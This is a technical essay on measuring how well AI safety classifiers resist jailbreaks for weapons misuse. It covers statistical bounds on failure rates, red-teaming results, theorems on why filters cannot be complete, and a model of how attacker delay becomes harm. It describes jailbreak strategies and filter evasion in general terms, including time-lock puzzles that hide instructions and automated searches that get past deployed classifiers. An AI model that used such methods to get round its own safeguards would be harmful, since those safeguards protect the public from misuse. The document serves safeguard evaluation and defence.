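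The same counts give an estimate of how many species remain unseen. Ecologists square the number of species seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. If the red team had seen 12 kinds of attack once and six kinds twice, the estimate would be about $12^2/(2 \times 6) = 12$ kinds still to find. After 12 hours, the fuzzer in Böhme's example had covered an estimated 78% of the routes it could reach, and after a day it had covered 98%. A developer could use such an estimate to decide whether more red-teaming is worth the money.

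This is harder to apply to a classifier than to an image library. Böhme could learn from harmless inputs because each one takes a route through the code that the fuzzer can record. A learned classifier performs nearly the same operations on every text, so harmless or blocked requests leave no comparable record, and the tester can count only successful attacks. The FAR.AI test produced no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When there are no successes to count, the rule of three is the better tool.

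The other reason is that somebody has to decide what counts as a "kind". A program's code fixes its routes, but testers can sort jailbreaks coarsely or finely. If each of the 63 universal variants against Grok 4.5 is its own kind, every kind has turned up once and the Good-Turing estimate is 100%. Sorting them by carrier technique gives at most 23 kinds, and the estimate would probably be far lower. Anyone who uses a Good-Turing estimate in a safety case should therefore fix the categories before the test and show how the estimate changes under other reasonable choices.

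The estimate can also be far too high when one test reveals many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely used branch that contains about a thousand pieces of code. The first input to enter that branch raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. With 100 inputs run so far, the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's remedy is to count the inputs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. A red team should likewise count the attacks that contain a technique seen only once, rather than the techniques themselves, since a single successful attack may combine several new techniques.

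### Proving that failures are very rare

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how many attacks follow. The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed a rate of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and an over 99% chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once is likely to fail again in similar words, but the chance of at least one success still rises quickly with repeated attempts, even when the rate per attempt is small.

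Engineers met this problem decades ago with software for critical roles. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the dependability people require of such software is often near or beyond the state of the art. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they wrote the paper in response to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing that directly would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

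*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but states that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

AI developers can attack a classifier much faster than real attackers do. A large company with automated attacks might be able to afford thirty million trials, enough to show a failure rate below one in ten million if the classifier never failed. But the result would apply only to the pool that the attacks came from.

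The rule of three also leaves out anything the assessor already knows. Bayesian methods bring it in. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Suppose the assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. After $n$ attacks with no success, the probability that the next $N$ all fail too is

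$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}.$$

A classifier that has withstood 1,000 random attacks therefore has an even chance of withstanding 1,000 more, and about a 0.1% chance of withstanding a million more.

This prior is arbitrary, though, and a more optimistic one would give a more optimistic answer. Conservative Bayesian inference limits the assessor's freedom to choose a prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), this supports the most pessimistic claims that the evidence allows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure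 in future.

Suppose the assessor is 50% sure that no attack in the pool works and has no opinion about how the other 50% is distributed. The classifier then withstands 1,000 random attacks. The table compares the two approaches.

| Further random attacks | Chance that all fail, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand | Worst-case chance that all fail, given a 50% belief that none works |
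|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

For a million further attacks, the worst-case answer is still almost the same as the assessor's 50% from before the test. This worst case puts the other half of the probability at a failure rate of about eight in a million, which a thousand attacks would almost always miss and a million would almost certainly reveal. The test therefore adds almost no assurance, which comes instead from whatever justified the initial 50%.

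A 50% belief that no attack at all works against a classifier is hard to justify, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic both doubt that models can be made fully robust. Assessors of conventional software can sometimes support a similar belief by pointing to a simple design or a proof. A belief that no *universal* jailbreak exists in a particular pool of known techniques is more plausible, especially if the developer has trained its classifier on those techniques.

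### Future attacks have to resemble the tests

All these methods need future attacks to be drawn in the same way as the test attacks. For fuzzing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that the estimate of residual risk applies to an attacker with no more resources than the tester and no more efficient a fuzzer. An attacker with a better search method has a different probability of finding a failure, which the test did not measure.

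The difference can be large even when attackers use the same techniques. In the FAR.AI test, 6.3% of the random variants were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer composed from the same techniques. Each figure is correct for the way its attacks were chosen. The rule of three doesn't really apply to the red-teamer's 500 variants, because they are a random sample only of what that person tends to try.

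Attackers can also use techniques from outside the pool. None of the 23 carrier techniques produced a universal jailbreak against the two better models. If the 23 were a random sample of all the carriers that people could invent, up to 12% of all carriers could still produce one. But Timm and colleagues took most of them from public sources, which developers also read to find weaknesses to fix. Public techniques are therefore probably less likely to work than new ones, so the true share among new techniques could be above 12%.

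The benchmark by Maple and colleagues has the same limit, since it covers only known classes of attack. They keep the exact attacks secret, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to the test, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a similar reason. Secrecy stops the tested attacks from becoming easier to defend against than others of the same kind, but it does not make them representative of attacks that nobody has thought of.

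The bound also assumes that the attacks are independent. If a red team writes 1,000 attacks as ten variations on each of 100 ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together, the team has run only 100 trials and its bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. Random selection from a fixed pool avoids this problem for claims about that pool, but most red-teaming isn't random. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that assuming independence can be very optimistic, and extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated.

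Many of the fuzzers used to test software learn as they search. They keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. In Böhme's small-scale example with an image library, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because the fuzzer had used what it learned to reach new parts of the program.

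*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk that remains after greybox fuzzing. A tester who stops when the estimate falls below the allowed risk might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. The paper also presents estimators that correct for this effect, but they apply to a fuzzer that the tester controls and can observe, and a developer has no such access to the people who attack its classifier.

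## What changes when the attacker adapts?

People who attack a classifier learn from its refusals. An adaptive adversary observes how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly, so they can succeed far more often than an average failure rate suggests.

Suppose two classifiers each let through 1% of harmful requests. The first makes its mistakes at random, so every request has a 1% chance of getting through, however the attacker words it. The second always blocks 99% of the possible ways to phrase a request and always passes the other 1%. A tester who samples attacks at random will measure the same failure rate for both. But an attacker who needs 200 answers will need about 20,000 attempts against the first classifier, since each answer takes 100 attempts on average. Against the second, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find a phrasing that works and can then reuse it for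 the other 199 answers, for a total of about 300.

Write $f(a)$ for the share of harmful requests that get through when someone uses attack $a$, and $A$ for the pool of possible attacks. Random testing estimates the quantity on the left, while an attacker is looking for the one on the right:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} f(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A} f(a).$$

The second classifier has an average failure rate of 1% and a maximum of 100%. How close an attacker gets to the maximum depends on how well they search for failures, so a safety case needs evidence about that search as well as about the classifier.

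### What expertise added in the FAR.AI test

FAR.AI's test of four models shows how much a better search can help an attacker. Timm and colleagues found that 63 of the 1,000 random variants were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the red-teamer's 500. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. An attacker picking variants at random would therefore need an average of about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini, while one picking from the red-teamer's list would need about 1.3 and 2.2.

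The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by average success rate, and the ranking was almost the same for random and expert attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random testing therefore showed where a model was weakest but underestimated how often expert attacks would succeed.

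Even the expert red-teamer's attacks were not adaptive. The red-teamer chose them from experience, spread them evenly over the 23 carrier techniques and did not tailor them to any model or domain. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that those models resist skilled use of known techniques, but much weaker evidence that either would resist someone who kept probing it for weeks.

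Attackers can also choose a model's settings. Timm and colleagues ran most models at a high reasoning level, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. They call this choice conservative, and it is if the aim is to avoid exaggerating a model's weaknesses. A safety case has to avoid understating them, so it needs results for the weakest setting that users can select.

### What it means that red-teamers found nothing

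A developer can measure the search directly by paying capable people to attack the classifier and recording how long they take. Anthropic published two such tests of its first classifiers in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues published several more of their successors in January 2026. The main ones set different standards for a universal jailbreak:

| Test | Effort | What one jailbreak had to achieve | Universal jailbreaks found |
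|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty programme | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Detailed answers to all ten questions | None |
| Public challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Detailed answers to all eight questions | One, plus one borderline |
| Intermediate two-stage system | 569,000 queries | Answers to all eight questions, in detail similar to an unguarded model's | None in the bounty programme |
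| Final two-stage system | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | Answers to all eight questions, with at least half an unguarded model's detail | None |

In the first bounty programme, people attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic's other main result, the fall in automated attack success from 86% to 4.4%, came from a later, more practical version. A developer that combined the two results would therefore be relying on human testing of a classifier it had not deployed.

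Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours of testing also didn't show that they were rarer than one per 3,000 hours. If people find them at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. The public challenge later produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time.

Assuming a constant rate may also be too optimistic. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days of the week-long challenge, but four people did in the last two. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be about one in 150. The participants may have been learning the classifier's weaknesses. The prizes of \$10,000 and \$20,000 may also have contributed, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

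Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and because Anthropic did not fix the classifiers during the week. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were detailed enough. Anthropic also judged that two of the four successful participants had not found anything close to a universal jailbreak, although they had obtained all eight answers. But their methods would have been enough for an attacker who needed only those eight answers.

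The final system in the table refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the red-teamers were testing a classifier that a company could practically deploy. After 30 hours, they found one serious jailbreak, which reached the required detail on more than five of the eight questions. It fell short of the strict standard, but it would count as universal under the paper's general definition, which requires success on only a majority of questions.

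Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by the number of such serious jailbreaks per thousand queries. The final system's rate was nearly four times lower than the first-generation design's, with one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. But if the final system had been no better than the first, red-teamers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

How well a classifier withstands attack depends heavily on who the attacker is. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the intermediate system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search can evade deployed classifiers.

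Complicated jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, but this effect seems to be shrinking as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. They recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on this loss.

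### Who should do the attacking

The British AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation set out five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers and its assumptions about them. It then describes the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next it gathers evidence, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it, and plans regular retesting. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

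Clymer and colleagues base their advice about red teams on the evidence step, and it covers the team's competence, incentives and access. They want to hire people with a record of evading safeguards and to build a varied team that will try many approaches. They worry that red-teamers will get bored and stop looking for new attacks. They also say red-teamers should be penalized for actions that would get a real account banned, since otherwise they may develop noisy attacks that no sensible attacker would use.

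Payment affects what red-teamers look for. During their tests, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to \$35,000, paid less for jailbreaks that answered only a few questions, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. They also gave participants sample questions and marking schemes, which improved the submissions. If a programme pays nearly as much for a partial jailbreak as for a universal one, it may find few universal ones simply because participants have little reason to look for them.

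### What a safety case has to assume about the attacker

Even a competent red team represents only the attacker the developer has in mind, so the safety case has to describe that attacker in enough detail for a critic to disagree with the description.

The most obvious assumption is about the red-teamers' skill. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be more competent on average than novices. A developer can check this by giving both groups the same harmless practice targets. A more cautious developer would base its estimate on the fastest red-teamer, because one skilled person can supply many unskilled people with attacks that work.

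The novice in their example has less than \$30,000, which could still pay for many random searches against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. To test the assumption about money, the developer can give red-teamers the same budget as the attacker and let them spend it on anything the attacker could buy, including other people's jailbreaks. The developer also has to offer rewards that are competitive with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere, or the best finders may not report theirs.

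A red-teaming programme can add up to many hours even if each participant spends little time on it. The 183 people in Anthropic's first programme spent about 16 hours each on average, and the 339 in the public challenge about 11. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, universal jailbreaks against the first-generation design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one found against a later design took 100. A developer worried about patient attackers should therefore let some red-teamers work on the same system for months, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, instead of adding up many short efforts.

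The safety case also has to specify how much the attacker knows about the defence. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team should have that description beforehand. The cautious choice is to tell red-teamers more than any outsider is likely to learn.

It is harder to decide how much feedback to give red-teamers. A developer could hide the correct answers from them and penalise wrong submissions, which comes closest to a real attacker's position. Clymer and colleagues instead score an unlimited number of submissions, at a rate of up to about one every five minutes. The most cautious option is to give red-teamers the correct answers in advance, so that they can see immediately where the model went wrong, but forbid them to feed those answers back to the model. Whichever option the developer chooses, the test should reveal at least as much about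 what the classifier blocks as the live service does.

An attacker with many accounts can survive many bans. Banning red-teamers would waste their time and make the results erratic, so Clymer and colleagues instead tell them when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. To estimate the penalty, a second red team tries to get new accounts past identity checks, and experts then adjust for illegal methods the team can't use. The assumed penalty matters because heavy probing is easy to notice. Cunningham and colleagues counted as red-teamers only people whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, a hundred times the rate for ordinary traffic.

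When attackers share jailbreaks, a safety case has to consider whether anyone can find one, rather than whether a typical attacker can. One of the 339 entries in the public challenge produced a clearly universal jailbreak. If each person has a one in 339 chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people succeeds is about 95%. The AI Security Institute expects more people to try, and more methods to become available, after release. A cautious safety case would assume that any jailbreak someone finds will reach the attackers the case is concerned with. Red-teamers can test how fast that happens by watching the forums and markets where people trade jailbreaks.

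Assumptions about attackers' skill go out of date as AI assistants improve. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers use other AI models. A cautious developer would insist that they do, and would provide the strongest models available, including ones without safeguards. The developer could repeat the test when a better assistant comes out, even if its own classifier hasn't changed, because novices with automated tools may do better than last year's experts.

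Finally, attackers may switch to a different model. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, and warn that people stopped by one model could try another. A well-guarded model adds little risk if a badly guarded one already gives the same help, which can make the safety case for the well-guarded model look stronger. But an attacker can also get the easy answers elsewhere and need the best model for only a few hard ones. If that reduces the number of answers they need from it from 200 to 20, a jailbreak that is slow to use may be good enough. The developer can test this by letting red-teamers use competing models freely and counting the requests for which they still need the developer's model.

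The attacker may even find weaker safeguards on the developer's own model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A test of the company's main app is little evidence of how well safeguards would stop an attacker who can reach the same model through a partner with looser filters.

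### Can any filter be complete?

The difficulty described so far is practical, but several theoretical papers argue that under certain conditions no filter can catch everything, however much the developer spends.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filtering a model's output by its meaning can be an undecidable problem, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. It also shows that permitted answers can be combined into a forbidden one, so a filter could judge each answer correctly and still fail. It concludes that developers should treat filtering as a security problem instead of expecting better classifiers to solve it.

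Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, a much faster prompt filter cannot tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, since a filter that rejects everything is trivially safe. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model because a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. Their proof hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool that lets anyone lock a message quickly but takes a long computation to open. The model they construct does enough computation to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot, so it cannot distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt.

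The theorem shows that some models have no efficient prompt filter, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They answer that flaws that seem contrived sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, thieves stole more than \$60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models lack an efficient prompt filter.

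This first theorem does not apply to output filters, which check the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for those, which holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. They note that when harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Instructions for a known weapon are probably closer to the easy case, but their overlap with legitimate biology makes filtering them far from trivial.

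Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorem about prompt filters assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Cunningham and colleagues' final system fits that assumption in part, because a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges exchanges with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the system also uses a probe that reads the larger model's activations, so it is not entirely outside the model. The theorem does not cover the probe, and nobody has proved that the probe catches what the weaker filter misses.

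*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that wraps a model and alters what reaches it cannot remove all failures if it is continuous and preserves usefulness. Continuity means that a tiny change in the input makes only a tiny change in what the defence does. A request exactly on the border between harmless and harmful has harmless neighbours arbitrarily close to it. The defence must leave those neighbours unchanged to remain useful, so by continuity it must leave the border request unchanged too. The theorem does not obviously apply to a classifier that simply blocks requests, because such a classifier's behaviour jumps at the threshold and so is not continuous.

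*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) looks for gaps in particular classifiers using formal verification, which relies on proof instead of sampling. It defines regions of harmful content mathematically and checks whether the classifier passes anything inside them. All three classifiers it examined had gaps in every configuration. These classifiers were trained for the paper to detect toxic language, and a point in a mathematical region may not correspond to any text that a person could type. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who hopes to replace red-teaming with proof, because here the proofs showed that the classifiers had gaps.

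A filter with infinitely many errors may still rarely fail in practice. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for instance, but only ten of them from one to one billion. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point about its own impossibility result, which does not set a minimum on a filter's average error or determine how likely or expensive a successful attack is. Measurements of those quantities can therefore matter greatly to a deployment decision without contradicting the theorem.

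### Protection through cost

The natural reply to the impossibility results is that a classifier protects people by making misuse harder and doesn't have to make it impossible. The theorems rule out the claim that no jailbreak exists, which a sensible developer wouldn't make. They don't rule out claims about how much effort misuse takes or how much harm results.

Some evidence suggests that developers can make safeguards harder to bypass. According to Computer Weekly's account of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found a way to bypass every system it tested, but the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

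However, several hours of expert time is not much. An expert could spend that long as a hobby, and a novice willing to work for more than two weeks might succeed with good tools. The effort is also easy to share. If a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and 100 people use it, that is 18 minutes of searching per person.

The argument that misuse takes too much effort is stronger when attackers have to repeat that effort. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours and a novice can use only three answers a day, so a project that needs 200 answers would take 67 days. If the developer discovered and repaired each jailbreak within a day, and each new one took 30 hours to find, the attacker would have to search for about 2,000 hours. But a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may go unnoticed, in which case the attacker can search for 30 hours once and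 use the same jailbreak for all 200 answers.

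## How does the effort of a jailbreak translate into harm?

An attacker who would probably spend 30 hours searching for a jailbreak may give up if the search takes 2,000. Clymer and colleagues rely on this difference in their uplift model, which estimates yearly harm from red-team results. The model treats safeguards purely as a source of delay. Attackers will spend a limited time on an attack, and they stop before they succeed if getting past the safeguards takes up too much of it.

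### From delay to expected harm

The model has seven inputs:

- $a$ is the number of misuse attempts per year. Only an effort of more than two weeks by a novice counts as an attempt.
- $D$ is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds, for example in deaths or money.
- $w(t)$ describes how long people persist, as the share of attempts that end after $t$ days. (Clymer and colleagues call the time invested $T$, the letter they also use for the risk threshold.)
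- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ is the chance that an attempt lasting $t$ days succeeds without the AI model.
- $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the same chance with the AI model and no safeguards.
- $Q$ is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded model.
- $E(r)$ is the total time it takes to get $r$ of those requests past the safeguards.

Threat experts estimate the first four, using tests of the unguarded model's capabilities for $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$. Only $E(r)$ comes from attacking the safeguards.

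The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long people persist:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Putting $p_{\text{none}}$ into this formula gives the risk without the AI model, $R_{\text{none}}$. Putting in $p_{\text{post}}$, the chance of success with the safeguarded model, gives $R_{\text{post}}$. The uplift is the difference, $U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$. (The paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ in its equation for $R_{\text{none}}$, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, that equation would mean that a safeguarded model could never add any risk.)

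Nobody can measure $p_{\text{post}}$ directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the other curves:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

An attacker who makes $Q$ requests a day to an unguarded model needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests. Safeguards delay the attacker's $r$th request by $E(r)$ days but don't change the chance of success after $r$ requests. They therefore shift the curve of success over time to the right without lowering it. The delay grows with each request if every answer needs a fresh jailbreak, but stops growing once the attacker has a universal jailbreak.

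### An invented example

Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Five of them give up after 30 days, four after 90 and one after 200. With the unguarded model, anyone who reaches day 20, after 60 requests at three a day, has a 2% chance of success. All ten get that far, so we would expect $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$ successes a year, or one every five years.

If safeguards make those 60 answers take 100 days to get, the 2% chance of success comes on day 120, by which time nine of the ten people have given up. The expected number of successes falls to $1 \times 0.02 = 0.02$ a year. If, without AI, the 200-day attempt would succeed 0.2% of the time and the shorter ones never, the expected number without AI is 0.002 a year. The uplift is then $0.02 - 0.002 = 0.018$ successes a year, and multiplying it by $D$ gives the expected harm.

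If one attacker then publishes a jailbreak that works for all 60 requests, the others need no effort to evade the classifier. The risk returns to 0.2 successes a year and the uplift rises elevenfold to 0.198, although neither the AI model nor the classifier has changed.

| Delay from evading safeguards | Attempts that last long enough | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 days | 10 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
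| More than 10, up to 70 days | 5 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| More than 70, up to 180 days | 1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| More than 180 days | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

Extra delay lowers the risk only if it makes more attackers give up. Increasing the delay from 65 days to 75 cuts the uplift by more than 80%, but increasing it from 75 to 175 doesn't change the risk at all, even though it more than doubles the attackers' work. Real attackers would give up at many different times, so the risk would fall more gradually, but the estimate would still depend on how many of them give up after roughly the delay that the safeguards add.

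The last row needs a small correction to the model. When the delay is very long, the shifted curve gives no successes, so the uplift becomes negative, as if the safeguards also slowed down people who never use the AI model. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards can still work without the AI model, so the developer should use whichever of $p_{\text{post}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ is higher for each length of attempt.

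### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but say that all can be made conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easy for some assumptions, but for others the cautious choice removes much of the benefit the developer wants to claim.

**No attempt succeeds in less than two weeks.** A developer can make this assumption more cautious by shortening the two-week cut-off and raising $a$ to include the shorter attempts.

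**The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year.** In practice, more people may try if a helpful AI model is available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and found that AI added risk through all four factors it considered: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. A developer can allow for this by using a higher $a$ for the world with the AI model than for the world without it. With 15 attempts instead of ten, spread over the same lengths of time, the uplift in the example rises from 0.018 to 0.028.

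**Attempts are independent.** If attempts merely tend to succeed or fail together, the expected number of successes stays the same, because expected values add whether or not events are linked. The assumption causes problems when attackers share jailbreaks. The most cautious choice is to assume that every jailbreak spreads immediately, but in the example, the safeguards would then offer no protection once one person found a universal jailbreak. As a compromise, Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers use any jailbreak they can find or buy, so that $E(r)$ reflects the sharing that has already happened.

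**One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.** This is false if the model also makes a successful attack more damaging. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula, which lets the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success each differ between the worlds with and without AI. AI help might also make people more persistent, because they can see progress. If the four people who stop at 90 days in the example carried on for another month, the risk with safeguards would rise fivefold to 0.1.

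One assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. This is false if they get the easy answers elsewhere. Letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests is a conservative choice of order, but $E(r)$ should then cover only the requests that no other source can answer.

**Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more.** Clymer and colleagues advise setting this number at an upper bound. This is cautious in the test, where red-teamers may collect that many answers before the developer repairs the hole, but in the equation for $p_{\text{post}}$ a higher number lowers the estimated risk. If novices in the example make one request a day instead of three, they need only 20 answers to reach day 20. At the same pace, evasion takes 33 days instead of 100, so they reach the 2% chance on day 53. The people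 who persist for 90 days now benefit too, and the risk is 0.1 instead of 0.02. A cautious developer therefore needs a high number for the test's repair rule and a low one for the equation.

### Attackers whom delay does not stop

Some kinds of harm require so few answers that evading the safeguards takes hardly any time. If an attacker needed only six of the 60 answers, getting them would take ten days at the same pace. All ten people would still reach their 2% chance before giving up, so the safeguards would not reduce the risk. Clymer and colleagues also leave fast-moving threats as an open question, because a developer may not be able to react before the harm is done.

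The model also covers only one route to harm at a time. A developer can run it for every route and add up the results, but attackers who find one route blocked may switch to another, and separate models leave this out. One route can also lead to another. Anterola and colleagues add up ten kinds of cyberattack as if they were separate, though they note that stolen passwords, for instance, can be used to start a ransomware attack. They recommend that a more mature model represent such links explicitly.

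Skilled attackers are a bigger problem, because a delay of 100 days matters little to a state laboratory that works on a weapon for five years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states may gain less from AI in relative terms, since they can already do so much, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose AI raised one state programme's chance of success from 50% to 55%. That is a relative increase of only 10%, but it adds 0.05 expected successes, nearly three times the uplift from all ten novices in the example. The review also warns that insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring. A safety case that uses the uplift model therefore has to exclude skilled attackers and insiders from its scope or address them with another argument.

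### What trials say about the chance of success

The inputs with the best evidence are $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. This is close to the comparison the uplift model needs.

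Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, which is the kind of time saving that the uplift model describes.

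In the invented example, the unguarded model makes a 200-day attempt ten times as likely to succeed. Replacing the ten with 1.42 would cut the uplift from 0.018 to about 0.0008, and using 2.62 would cut it to about 0.003. It would be rash for a developer to use either number, because a real project involves many tasks, across which small advantages could multiply, but also includes obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out. The AI models in the trial also date from mid-2025. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and that a team of four needed more than a year to set it up. Estimates of $p_{\text{pre}}$ from such trials will therefore usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

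Computer-based studies have produced quite different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on written and programming tasks. Much of the gap is probably because knowing the right answer and carrying it out at a laboratory bench are different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists other trials with human participants. Some found no significant effect, and one found a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4.

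Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence about $E(r)$. In their study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If attackers had as little difficulty with the requests they need, evasion would take almost no time. However, the participants were answering test questions rather than planning an attack, and classifiers have improved since.

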